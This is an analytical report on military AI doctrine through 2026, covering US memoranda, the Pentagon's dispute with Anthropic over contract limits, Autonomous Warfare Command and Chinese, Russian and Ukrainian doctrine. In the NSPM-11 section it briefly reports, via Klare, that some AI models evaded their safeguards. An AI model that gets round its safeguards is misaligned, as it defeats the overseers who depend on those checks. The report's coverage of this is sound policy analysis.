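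By the end of 2024, no rival states had adopted an incidents agreement or a marking system for autonomous weapons. The texts they agreed on are easier to test because most have identifiable sources.

The Political Declaration did not require the Pentagon to change its policy. Its measure on unintended bias is almost word for word one of the ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, and Steene and Jenks cite Directive 3000.09 as an example of the senior oversight the Declaration requires. NATO had adopted very similar principles in 2021, so the Declaration also contained little new for the allies who made up much of its membership.

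Some endorsing states wrote new rules afterwards. Britain's defence ministry published detailed instructions for making military AI dependable in November 2024, but these carried out principles it had adopted in 2022. The Declaration is more likely to have influenced Japan, which endorsed it in 2023. In June 2025, Japan's defence ministry published guidelines that require extra reviews for high-risk AI in weapons research. Yet Japan had opposed fully autonomous lethal weapons for years and was also writing rules for civilian AI, so it might have adopted the guidelines anyway. There is no public evidence that any government cancelled or redesigned a weapon because it had endorsed the Declaration.

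The Declaration may have done more for governments that had no existing policy. The endorsing states met in March 2024 and set up working groups, and UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes a programme of expert exchanges, shared practices and help for states that need it. An official in a small defence ministry could use the text to argue for a testing budget. But these contacts were among friendly states and could not reassure a rival that did not take part. Support from the leading powers was also fragile. The United States, which had endorsed the Seoul blueprint, and China both declined to join the declaration issued at the next REAIM summit, in Spain in 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

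The Lima statement did not restrict anything the United States was known to be planning. The Biden administration's nuclear policy of October 2022 already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions, a broader commitment than the one Biden made with Xi. Three weeks before Lima, the White House had forbidden national security agencies to use AI in ways that would remove the human from that loop. Congress wrote a version of the principle into law after Lima, in December 2024, but some of its members had introduced a bill on the subject in April 2023.

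The answer is less certain for China because it publishes little about its nuclear forces. No public evidence shows that it had planned to let software order a launch, and its leaders have always kept nuclear weapons under tight political control. Horowitz and Scharre predicted in 2021 that most states would sign such a pledge only if it already matched their procedures. They thought the pledge could still be useful, since officials can cite a public promise when a colleague proposes something reckless. The UN General Assembly later took note of the Lima statement and urged other countries to make similar ones.

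Russia would have given up more by making such a pledge. The Soviet Union built a reportedly semi-automatic system called Perimeter to ensure its forces could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. A government that fears such an attack may see some automation as a safeguard, and may feel more pressure to strike first without it. Horowitz and Scharre also proposed banning uncrewed submarines and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons and return to base. No country was known to have any in service, but Russian officers had discussed an uncrewed nuclear bomber, so the ban might have ruled out a weapon that a nuclear power wanted. Neither the Seoul blueprint nor the Lima statement included the ban.

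## United States doctrine and AI, 2025 to December 2026

In National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), Biden told American security agencies to adopt AI faster, but within limits. He issued it three weeks before he met Xi in Lima in November 2024. Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). Between the two memoranda, American officials wrote three other documents that matter for military AI, and the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, over who decides how the military may use a model.

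### From NSM-25 to the Pentagon's AI strategy

Biden also wanted the United States to lead. The full title of his memorandum, reproduced in the online archive AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, puts American leadership first, security uses second and safety third. Most of the limits were in a framework published alongside it. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses needing extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk.

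On 23 January 2025, in his first week back in office, Trump ordered officials to end the measures Biden had adopted to regulate advanced AI (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*), but NSM-25 remained in place for another sixteen months. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, which described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, mainly against China, and proposed to win by removing regulations that slowed companies down. International diplomacy was one of the plan's three pillars, but it mostly meant selling American AI to friendly countries, enforcing export controls and resisting Chinese influence in international bodies, so the plan offered little to reassure a rival.

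The National Security Strategy of November 2025 linked AI to American planners' fear of a war over Taiwan. It listed AI and autonomous systems among the fields that would decide future military power. It also made deterring such a war a priority, ideally by preserving "military overmatch", which means superiority so great that an opponent cannot compete.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon. He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within about a month of their public release. He also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, in a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Companies that signed could not add their own restrictions to those already in the law.

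| Document | Aim | Main limits on the government | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, October 2024 | American leadership in safe AI | Prohibited uses; extra checks on high-impact ones | Little; testing by a civilian agency was voluntary |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "Global dominance" | Few new ones | Innovate faster, with less regulation |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Faster military adoption | Existing law | Accept "any lawful use" |
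| NSPM-11, June 2026 | "Technical overmatch" | Existing law, testing and the chain of command | Give up any power to disable or alter military systems |

The aim of US AI policy changed less between the Biden and Trump administrations than the restrictions did. Biden's officials already wanted as large a lead as possible in some technologies, and Trump's officials stated the same aim more bluntly. But Biden's rules mainly restricted government agencies, while by 2026 the new rules mainly restricted the companies that supplied them. Since September 2026, the Trump administration's official term for AI has been "Super Intelligence", which does not imply AI beyond human ability.

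### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" clause, and the resulting dispute is the best available test of how far security doctrine can bind a private developer. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

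Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. They prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help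 the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

The Pentagon's case was that military commanders, unlike companies, answer to elected leaders, so a supplier that forbids a lawful operation is making a decision that belongs to the government. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February 2026 that the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Michael also feared that Claude might stop working when troops needed it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) attributes this fear partly to an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

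The argument about democratic control is strong, but it is not a reply to Amodei's point about reliability. A law can permit an autonomous weapon that Claude is not good enough to run, and the people who trained and tested Claude are well placed to judge whether it is. Pentagon officials could reply that they would listen to the warning, run their own tests and then decide. The two sides disagreed much more about who should make the final decision than about whether Claude was ready.

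Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

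Hegseth relied on two laws for the label, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished it for criticising the administration's views on AI, and that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the law at issue. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before he called it a danger.

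The appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to stop it working, and the majority held that good intentions are no defence. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. They accepted that the company's public advocacy was protected speech, but concluded that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, as Bot Mutiny reports.

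The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid its use in defence work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). It does not restore the wider bans that Lin struck down. After a similar split between the courts in April, MeriTalk explained that contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work and that other agencies could keep buying it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision as well.

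Hegseth's demand clearly came from policy. Officials had asked Anthropic for the same terms months before the quarrel became public, and the January strategy applied them to every supplier. The motive for the punishment is less clear. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals judges saw an ordinary response to a supplier that would not agree to terms. If Lin is right, officials applied the label more from political anger than from doctrine.

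The government could not make Anthropic sign. It could stop buying from the company, which it could have done without any label, and it could make refusal expensive. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether a court would let a president compel a company to supply a model on terms it rejects.

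The Pentagon got what it wanted from other companies. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight leading AI developers to put their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. That pressure is real, although according to Hegseth, the other suppliers had never objected. The Pentagon also found replacements when Google left Project Maven in 2018, but Google faced no penalty, so companies now have more reason to think carefully before refusing.

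### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump put the lesson his officials drew from the dispute into NSPM-11 before either court had finished its case. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists "technical overmatch" against adversaries and competitors as an aim and promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". Because two rivals cannot both have overmatch, a Chinese planner who takes the words literally will conclude that the United States would rather race ahead than see both sides hold back, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The planner might instead discount the language, since presidents exaggerate for voters at home.

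The memorandum groups its policies under four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
- Adaptation: they should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build or customise their own where security or the mission requires it.
- Assurance: systems must work reliably, and agencies must test them and be able to monitor and correct them.
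- Accountability: commanders and agency heads answer for lawful use, and may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

The most important new rule is part of the assurance pillar. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which missions depend, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. The military reason is that a company able to switch off a system during a war could stop an operation, and so could a spy or hacker who got into the company's network.

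It is less clear whether the rule would apply to a company like Anthropic. Anthropic's restrictions were promises in a contract, and it had no means of turning Claude off. It already complied if "capability" means technical power, but not if the word includes the legal right to object. On that broader reading, no supplier that restricts how customers use its software would comply. An "any lawful use" clause would settle the matter, but that clause comes from Hegseth's strategy and is not in the public text of NSPM-11.

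Updates cause another difficulty. Keeping a model fixed prevents changes the government doesn't know about, but the model soon falls behind newer ones, and Trump also ordered agencies to adopt new models quickly. Officials therefore have to approve each new version. They can test how it behaves, but its developer chooses the training that produces that behaviour, so the company still influences the next system even though the rule limits its power over the one in use.

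Trump directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies, including their work as subcontractors. A single refusal does not seem to be enough to trigger this. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. An agency that badly needs a model can therefore keep it temporarily, which gives the best developers some bargaining power.

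Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* presents separate assessments of the memorandum by two specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency (NSA) official, attributes the memorandum to the government's dependence on technology it did not build and cannot replicate. Because officials need the companies, they offer lucrative contracts, threaten to cancel them, and bring in several suppliers so that none becomes indispensable. Nguyen thinks the memorandum settles who controls a system once it is in use, but not who decides which uses are lawful, and that Congress should settle the second question.

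This dependence on commercial models complicates the claim that doctrine shapes AI. In 1983 DARPA could set a target speed for a robot vehicle and pay researchers to try to reach it. In 2026 the Pentagon mostly chooses among models that companies designed for office workers and programmers, and negotiates the terms. Its doctrine influences who gets contracts and what they say, but probably has much less influence on what the models can do.

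Trump also removed some traces of earlier diplomacy. By rescinding NSM-25 "and associated guidance", he seems to have cancelled the framework that forbade agencies to take people out of nuclear decisions. The public text of the new memorandum, NSPM-11, does not mention nuclear weapons. The cancellation does not show that anyone plans to automate a launch, because Congress's version of the principle, passed in December 2024, is still law, and a classified annex may cover the subject. Biden had also pressed for shared international norms, according to Nguyen. In NSPM-11, Trump asks the secretary of state for a strategy to work with allies against threats from foreign AI, but the memorandum contains nothing about talking to rivals. The administration still negotiated with China a few months later.

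### How cautious the memorandum is

Commentators have read NSPM-11 in nearly opposite ways. EPIC sees it as removing guardrails, and argues that a general instruction to respect civil liberties gives an agency very little guidance without the old framework's prohibitions and minimum practices. It also objects that Trump's wording refers to the rights of American citizens, although the Constitution also protects noncitizens in the United States.

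Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift towards rapid adoption, but notes that Trump kept Biden's language on human accountability while dropping several layers of review before deployment. It also calls enforcement of the civil liberties rules thin. A company that breaks the policy can lose its contracts, but the memorandum creates no dedicated body to check whether an agency is using AI for illegal surveillance.

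Michael Klare, writing in *Arms Control Today*, sees a government that has become more cautious and wants control of the technology. He considers the memorandum alongside an executive order of 2 June 2026, which lets the NSA decide when a model is powerful enough for government review before release, though developers submit their models voluntarily. Klare attributes the change to the quarrel with Anthropic, to models that evaded their safeguards, and to Claude Mythos, whose ability to find software flaws made officials worry about its release.

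These readings conflict less than they appear to, because the writers compare the memorandum with different documents and worry about different dangers. As Klare argues, the directives of June 2026 involve the government more closely in testing and controlling advanced models than the 2025 Action Plan did. They also put fewer specific limits on what agencies may do than NSM-25, which EPIC uses as its standard. Klare probably overstates the change on testing, since the Action Plan had already called for the government to evaluate the security risks of advanced models.

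Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the Political Declaration, finds more continuity than change. Both presidents wanted people in the chain of command to answer for what AI does. But he doubts that the Trump administration will respect the checks that make such accountability work. That doubt matters because so many of the limits now depend on the word "lawful". If officials interpret the law generously and nobody outside can examine their interpretation, the limits will be weak however firmly the memorandum states them. EPIC's reading is therefore the most convincing on how the government may use AI, and Klare's on how it treats companies.

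### The overdue update to Directive 3000.09

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. In late July, Tan was still discussing what the update should contain, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. Unless Hegseth approved one without releasing it, the January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is still in force.

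NSPM-11 describes the revision Trump wants only in general terms. The revision should ensure that the armed forces adopt AI deliberately and respect the chain of command. The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it, and does not say that a person must approve each attack. Horowitz thinks that an update was due anyway because the technology has changed so much, and that a clearer text could help the public, which often misunderstands the old one.

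*Small Wars Journal* suggested that the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or low-risk systems but keep a "human-in-the-loop" requirement for lethal ones. The 2023 directive has no such requirement. If Hegseth added one, he would tighten the policy, and the Pentagon would need to redesign or exempt any lethal weapon that attacks without a person's approval. If he instead kept the existing standard of human judgment and shortened the senior review, programme managers could more easily propose such weapons.

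In the annual defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also addressed cases in which the Pentagon waives its own rules. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* gives the provision's title as "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". Legislators who know about a waiver can question it, though secrecy may prevent them from telling the public.

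Because of the delay, officials now planning a headquarters for autonomous warfare may be far along in ordering weapons and training before they know the new rules.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The services, such as the Army and Navy, recruit people and buy equipment, while combatant commands direct operations. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so that it can do some of the services' work as well as direct operations. Special Operations Command, which has its own budget for specialised equipment, is the closest precedent.

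*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had already created the post of a single manager for unmanned systems in July. The new command would bring users closer to purchasing decisions. Hegseth attributed Ukraine's success more to a system that adapts quickly than to any one type of drone. He said soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs should therefore improve equipment together instead of waiting for headquarters.

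A temporary team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command. Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs trader who had been running the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, leads it with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. Vincent obtained their memo of 30 November, which sets these dates:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Tell the armed forces how to carry out the plan, and direct the services to create career fields for robotics |
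| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the command's buying and other powers with Congress |
| 7 January 2027 | Send Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

Initial operational capability usually means that a unit can do a basic version of its job, so the command might open with few forces of its own. The command also needs legislation that Congress has not passed. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. That might be enough to coordinate the services' drone programmes, but he cannot give the command money that Congress has not provided, and the start-up funds are also in doubt.

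A command with its own budget would meet Allison's condition for large changes, since leaders who want change would control the money. Without its own budget, the command would depend on services that may prefer crewed aircraft and ships. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). This is normal for a combatant command, but it gives the services a way to protect their existing programmes from inside the command.

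The project's name comes from the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, where an outnumbered English army used longbows to defeat the French. The name implies that better weapons can make up for smaller numbers, and DARPA had made much the same argument for Strategic Computing in 1983. Pentagon leaders had believed in autonomy since the Third Offset of 2014, but they created nothing like this command until they had watched cheap drones destroy expensive weapons in Ukraine and the Middle East. Older doctrine gave them a reason to want the technology, but they seem to have decided to reorganise around it because of what they saw in other countries' wars.

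### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that now protect the internet. Both had told the US government before the public. They kept the details secret and said the danger was not immediate. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Three days before the statement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to those standards faster. *The Record*, a cybersecurity news site, reported that American officials had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed the discovery was genuine.

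Anthropic took this discovery, which was of great value to security agencies, to the government first, even though the Pentagon was still excluding the company as a defence supplier on the grounds that it was a supply chain risk. Neither company has said that a law required it to share its findings. The voluntary cooperation arrangements Trump ordered in June may have helped, but the companies would have had good reasons to share anyway. Governments run many of the networks at risk, and publishing the methods could have helped criminals before anyone had time to replace the software.

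Foreign governments may find the order of disclosure less reassuring. The NSA both protects American networks and intercepts foreign communications, and knowing about a weakness in widely used cryptography helps with both. Even if American officials use the warning only for repairs, a Chinese official can't confirm that from outside. This is a particularly clear case of Jervis's problem of telling offence from defence. The public statement gave other countries a reason to hurry but no indication of which algorithms to replace first.

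## China, Russia and other military powers: doctrine and AI up to 2026

The Gulf War of 1991 alarmed Chinese officers. American forces used satellites, computer networks and precision weapons to defeat an Iraqi army that, like China's, relied on large numbers of Soviet-designed tanks and guns. In 1993 the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, began preparing for high-technology wars. By 2004 its planners had narrowed this to "informatised" war, in which the side with better networks and data has the advantage. They could therefore fit AI into their existing doctrine when it became useful a decade later.

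M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, argues in *Active Defense* (2019) that China has made major changes to its military strategy when foreign armies began fighting in a new way and the Communist Party's leaders were united. If so, Chinese doctrine partly comes from watching American wars, which makes it hard to separate doctrine from imitation.

### From informatised to intelligentised war

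Chinese leaders divide the PLA's modernisation into mechanisation (modern vehicles, ships and aircraft), informatisation (networks that connect them) and intelligentisation (AI that interprets the data so that commanders can act faster). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) connects this sequence with two PLA concepts of how to fight. In "system destruction warfare", the PLA would paralyse an enemy by striking its communication networks, sensors and headquarters instead of destroying its units one by one. In the newer "multi-domain precision warfare", the PLA would use AI to help find those weak points.

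In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and PLA researchers began asking whether software could help generals plan. The Chinese government's AI plan of July 2017 was mostly about the economy, but it also called for AI to support military command, war simulation and defence equipment. In its more cautious defence white paper of 2019, the government said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, but admitted that the PLA had not finished mechanising and urgently needed better information systems.

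China's current five-year plan, released in March 2026, treats AI as a present task. According to an English text of the *15th Five Year Plan 2026 2030*, the government will "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and ways to counter them, and will build an "intelligent military system". Xi Jinping repeated the goal of building this system to the Politburo on 30 July, Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reported. No earlier plan under Xi had mentioned unmanned and intelligent warfare, according to Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*.

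The plan also repeats a promise to modernise military theory, which Tang takes as a sign that leaders are unhappy with the results so far. New regulations on military theory, in force since 1 March 2026, include ways to measure how much a theory adds to combat effectiveness. They focus on joint operations in future wars, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*. An article in the military's newspaper, summarised in Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare*, urges planners to anticipate disruptive technologies and shape future wars instead of reacting to them.

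Chinese officers are supposed to work out how to fight and then order equipment to match, but a theorist can just as easily justify something engineers have already offered.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

Tenders are better evidence than slogans because they describe what the military intends to buy. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and studied those about command, communications, intelligence and targeting.

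Many requests concerned submarines. The PLA wanted AI to recognise vessels from sonar recordings, and to map the ocean's background noise, temperature and salinity, which affect how sound travels under water. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could matter greatly in a war over Taiwan. Other requests were for AI to work out satellites' orbits and likely capabilities, and to jam their signals. The American military depends heavily on satellites, so these requests fit the idea of attacking an enemy's information system.

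The PLA also asked for software to help commanders make decisions, including one system to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most large militaries want similar software, but Chinese leaders have complained for years that many of their officers cannot judge a situation or make decisions in battle. Probasco and colleagues think these leaders see AI as a way to compensate. This fits Kier's theory of military culture, since the PLA's low opinion of its own officers would be shaping how it uses a common kind of software.

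The evidence has large gaps. Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents and found no requests for major weapons. They did not count requests by purpose, so the emphasis on submarines is their impression from reading, and the originals are no longer online for others to check. Any navy with a serious rival wants to find submarines, so a proper test would compare the share of Chinese requests on the subject with the share in another navy's. A request also shows only what a buyer wanted. Many were for small, experimental projects due within three to six months, and nobody outside China knows how many produced something that worked.

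In April 2024 Xi Jinping broke up the Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and network units since 2015, and put the military's networks under a new Information Support Force. *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (Liang, 2026) describes three types of air force drone that send intelligence to the army, navy and rocket force. A Chinese expert called the drones terminals in the military's existing information system.

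Another expert, cited in the Global Times' *PLA's drone family expands as state media details GJ-11's combat capability* (2026), linked China's drones, including the GJ-11 stealth drone, to the air force's aim, adopted in 2004, of integrating air and space operations and coordinating attack with defence. State media want new aircraft to look like part of a long-standing plan, so such accounts may overstate how planned their development was.

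### Military-civil fusion in practice

Chinese officials complain that military-civil fusion works badly, although American officials often describe it as delivering any Chinese company's technology to the PLA. Xi set up a commission to lead the policy in 2017, but by 2019 the military's own newspaper was reporting that civilian participation had been slow or had stalled in some regions, according to Tang. The new five-year plan promises better channels for bringing civilian technology into the military. Its chapter on the subject describes the same policy without using the words "military-civil fusion", perhaps because foreign governments cite the phrase when they restrict trade. *Military official emphasizes innovation, self-reliance* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the political commissar of China's main defence technology university also called for closer links between advanced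 industry and combat forces.

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 AI contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Newer suppliers outside the traditional defence sector won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions, according to its executive summary. But eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned companies or institutions with defence ties. Military-civil fusion has brought in many small suppliers without displacing the established ones.

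The purchasing rules help explain why. Many PLA requests require a bidder to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out start-ups. But the PLA has also asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded only in 2023.

The government's goal of technological self-reliance also has practical limits. In a 2025 report published in BusinessWorld, Reuters found demand for Huawei's AI chips among organisations linked to the PLA, though it could not verify every tender that outside researchers had seen. Probasco and colleagues found requests for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD. PLA buyers seem to want Chinese chips under strong political pressure and American chips when they need the performance.

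### The security of the Party

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party rather than to the state, and Xi's concept of national security, announced in 2014, puts the Party's hold on power first. So when Chinese leaders call AI a security matter, they mean threats to Party rule as well as foreign armies. In 2025 Xi made security the organising principle of economic development, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *A Five-Year Plan for Managed Confrontation*, and a Politburo study session described AI as decisive for national power. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes a requirement, in force since 2022, that companies register algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Rules for generative AI that took effect in 2023 require its output to uphold "core socialist values".

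The PLA's tenders reflect the same concern. In one, it sought a tool to screen the social media activity of thousands of people, including signs of online gambling and the use of software to reach blocked foreign sites. In another, it sought a way to score personnel by the risky websites they had joined. Probasco and colleagues could not always tell whether such systems would watch soldiers or civilians. The PLA also requested portable equipment to create deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) in Tibet, which suggests that it is concerned with more than foreign enemies.

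Loyalty also affects who builds and commands the new forces. The PLA needs people who are both technically competent and politically reliable, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization*. That article draws partly on Zhang Youxia's commentary on the five-year plan. Zhang was then the PLA's most senior general, but in January 2026 Xi removed him and Liu Zhenli, the head of the joint staff. Official explanations cited corruption and undermining Xi's authority over the military, according to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026), from the US Marine Corps University. If Fravel is right that doctrine changes when the leadership is united, the purge may slow the shift to intelligentised war promised in the plan.

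The Chinese Communist Party's concern with control gives it a strong reason to keep people in charge of weapons, since political commissars can't vet an algorithm for loyalty as they would an officer. But leaders who distrust their officers may also prefer software, because officers can take bribes or join factions. No public evidence shows which consideration matters more to Xi.

### The 2021 position paper

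In December 2021 China submitted a paper on military AI to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). The paper urged states to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage", keep weapons under human control, ensure people can suspend them at any time, and avoid using immature technology that could cause serious harm. The ministry has since repeated the position, calling it "people-centered".

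China's practice is mostly compatible with these words because they are loose. A country trying to find American submarines could say that it only wants to reduce an American advantage. Short experimental contracts do not break a promise about premature use if the products stay in the laboratory. Human control is the hardest point to reconcile with China's practice. In February, The Washington Times (2026) described a Chinese report that foresaw air combat led by uncrewed systems under AI "decision-making and management systems". That report concerns the distant future and is not policy, but China has published no rule comparable to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 that anyone could use to check a Chinese weapon. The Belfer Center's researchers also found that China, unlike the United States, Britain and India, had not adopted formal principles for its military's use of AI.

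The Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, an Indian analysis, argues that Beijing wants to look like a responsible power. That is probably part of the explanation, but China's proposal also served its interests more directly. It opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" and called for removing barriers to technology, which would include American export controls. Its warning against absolute advantage was easy for China to make because the United States was ahead. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, based on 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022, found that many Chinese defence experts worried that the PLA was behind the United States in developing and fielding AI, though they also saw a chance to catch up or overtake.

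On 6 December 2026 the Chinese air force invited representatives of more than 30 countries to a seminar in Zhuhai, where it called for the "peaceful development" of unmanned intelligent technologies (People's Daily, *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, state television discussed how the GJ-11 drone's large weapons bay could carry more kinds of bombs and missiles. The seminar may improve communication between air forces, but the public account of it mentions no limit on any Chinese drone.

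### Russia

Russian officers inherited the Soviet reliance on massed artillery and the Soviet view that jamming an enemy's radios and radar is a form of combat in its own right. Both suited the war in Ukraine. In the 1980s Soviet theorists also wanted to link sensors to long-range weapons so that they could hit a target before it had time to move, but Soviet electronics were not good enough.

Before the full-scale invasion of 2022, Russian media described an automated command system called Bylina that would identify enemy transmissions and assign jammers to them, partly with AI. Bylina is the clearest case of Russian doctrine shaping an AI project, although its performance in combat is unknown. During the war, Russian developers built simpler tools. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari et al., 2026) describes Glaz, which calculates a target's coordinates from drone video,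 and Groza, which calculates the range and firing data for artillery. Gunners can use both without the single large command network that Western planners favour. Russia kept its doctrine of massed fire and used software to make that fire more accurate.

But the war in Ukraine also forced Russia to change. Drones account for an estimated 70 to 80 percent of the war's casualties, and Russian officials admitted that Russia was about a year and a half to two years behind Ukraine. In December 2024, Russia announced a separate branch for unmanned systems, ten months after Ukraine did. By 2025 it was collecting drone video, flight data and strike results on a large scale to improve its tactics.

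Much less is known about AI in Russia's nuclear forces. Zatsepina emphasises a Russian tradition of deliberate ambiguity and of shaping what an opponent believes. This tradition gives Moscow a reason to reveal little about such systems, including to diplomats seeking reassurance.

### Ukraine

Ukrainian soldiers changed how they fought before their leaders changed doctrine. Their army had inherited the same Soviet habits as Russia's, including centralised command and reliance on artillery, but it had fewer guns and, at times, far too few shells. Soldiers and volunteers therefore attached grenades and other explosives to cheap commercial drones.

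Ukraine's official steps came after its forces were already using the technology. Volunteers began developing Delta, a digital map that combines reports from drones, satellites and observers, years before the full-scale invasion. Units used it in 2022, and the government formally approved it for military use in February 2023. President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of a separate branch for unmanned systems in February 2024, after drones had been central to the fighting for more than a year.

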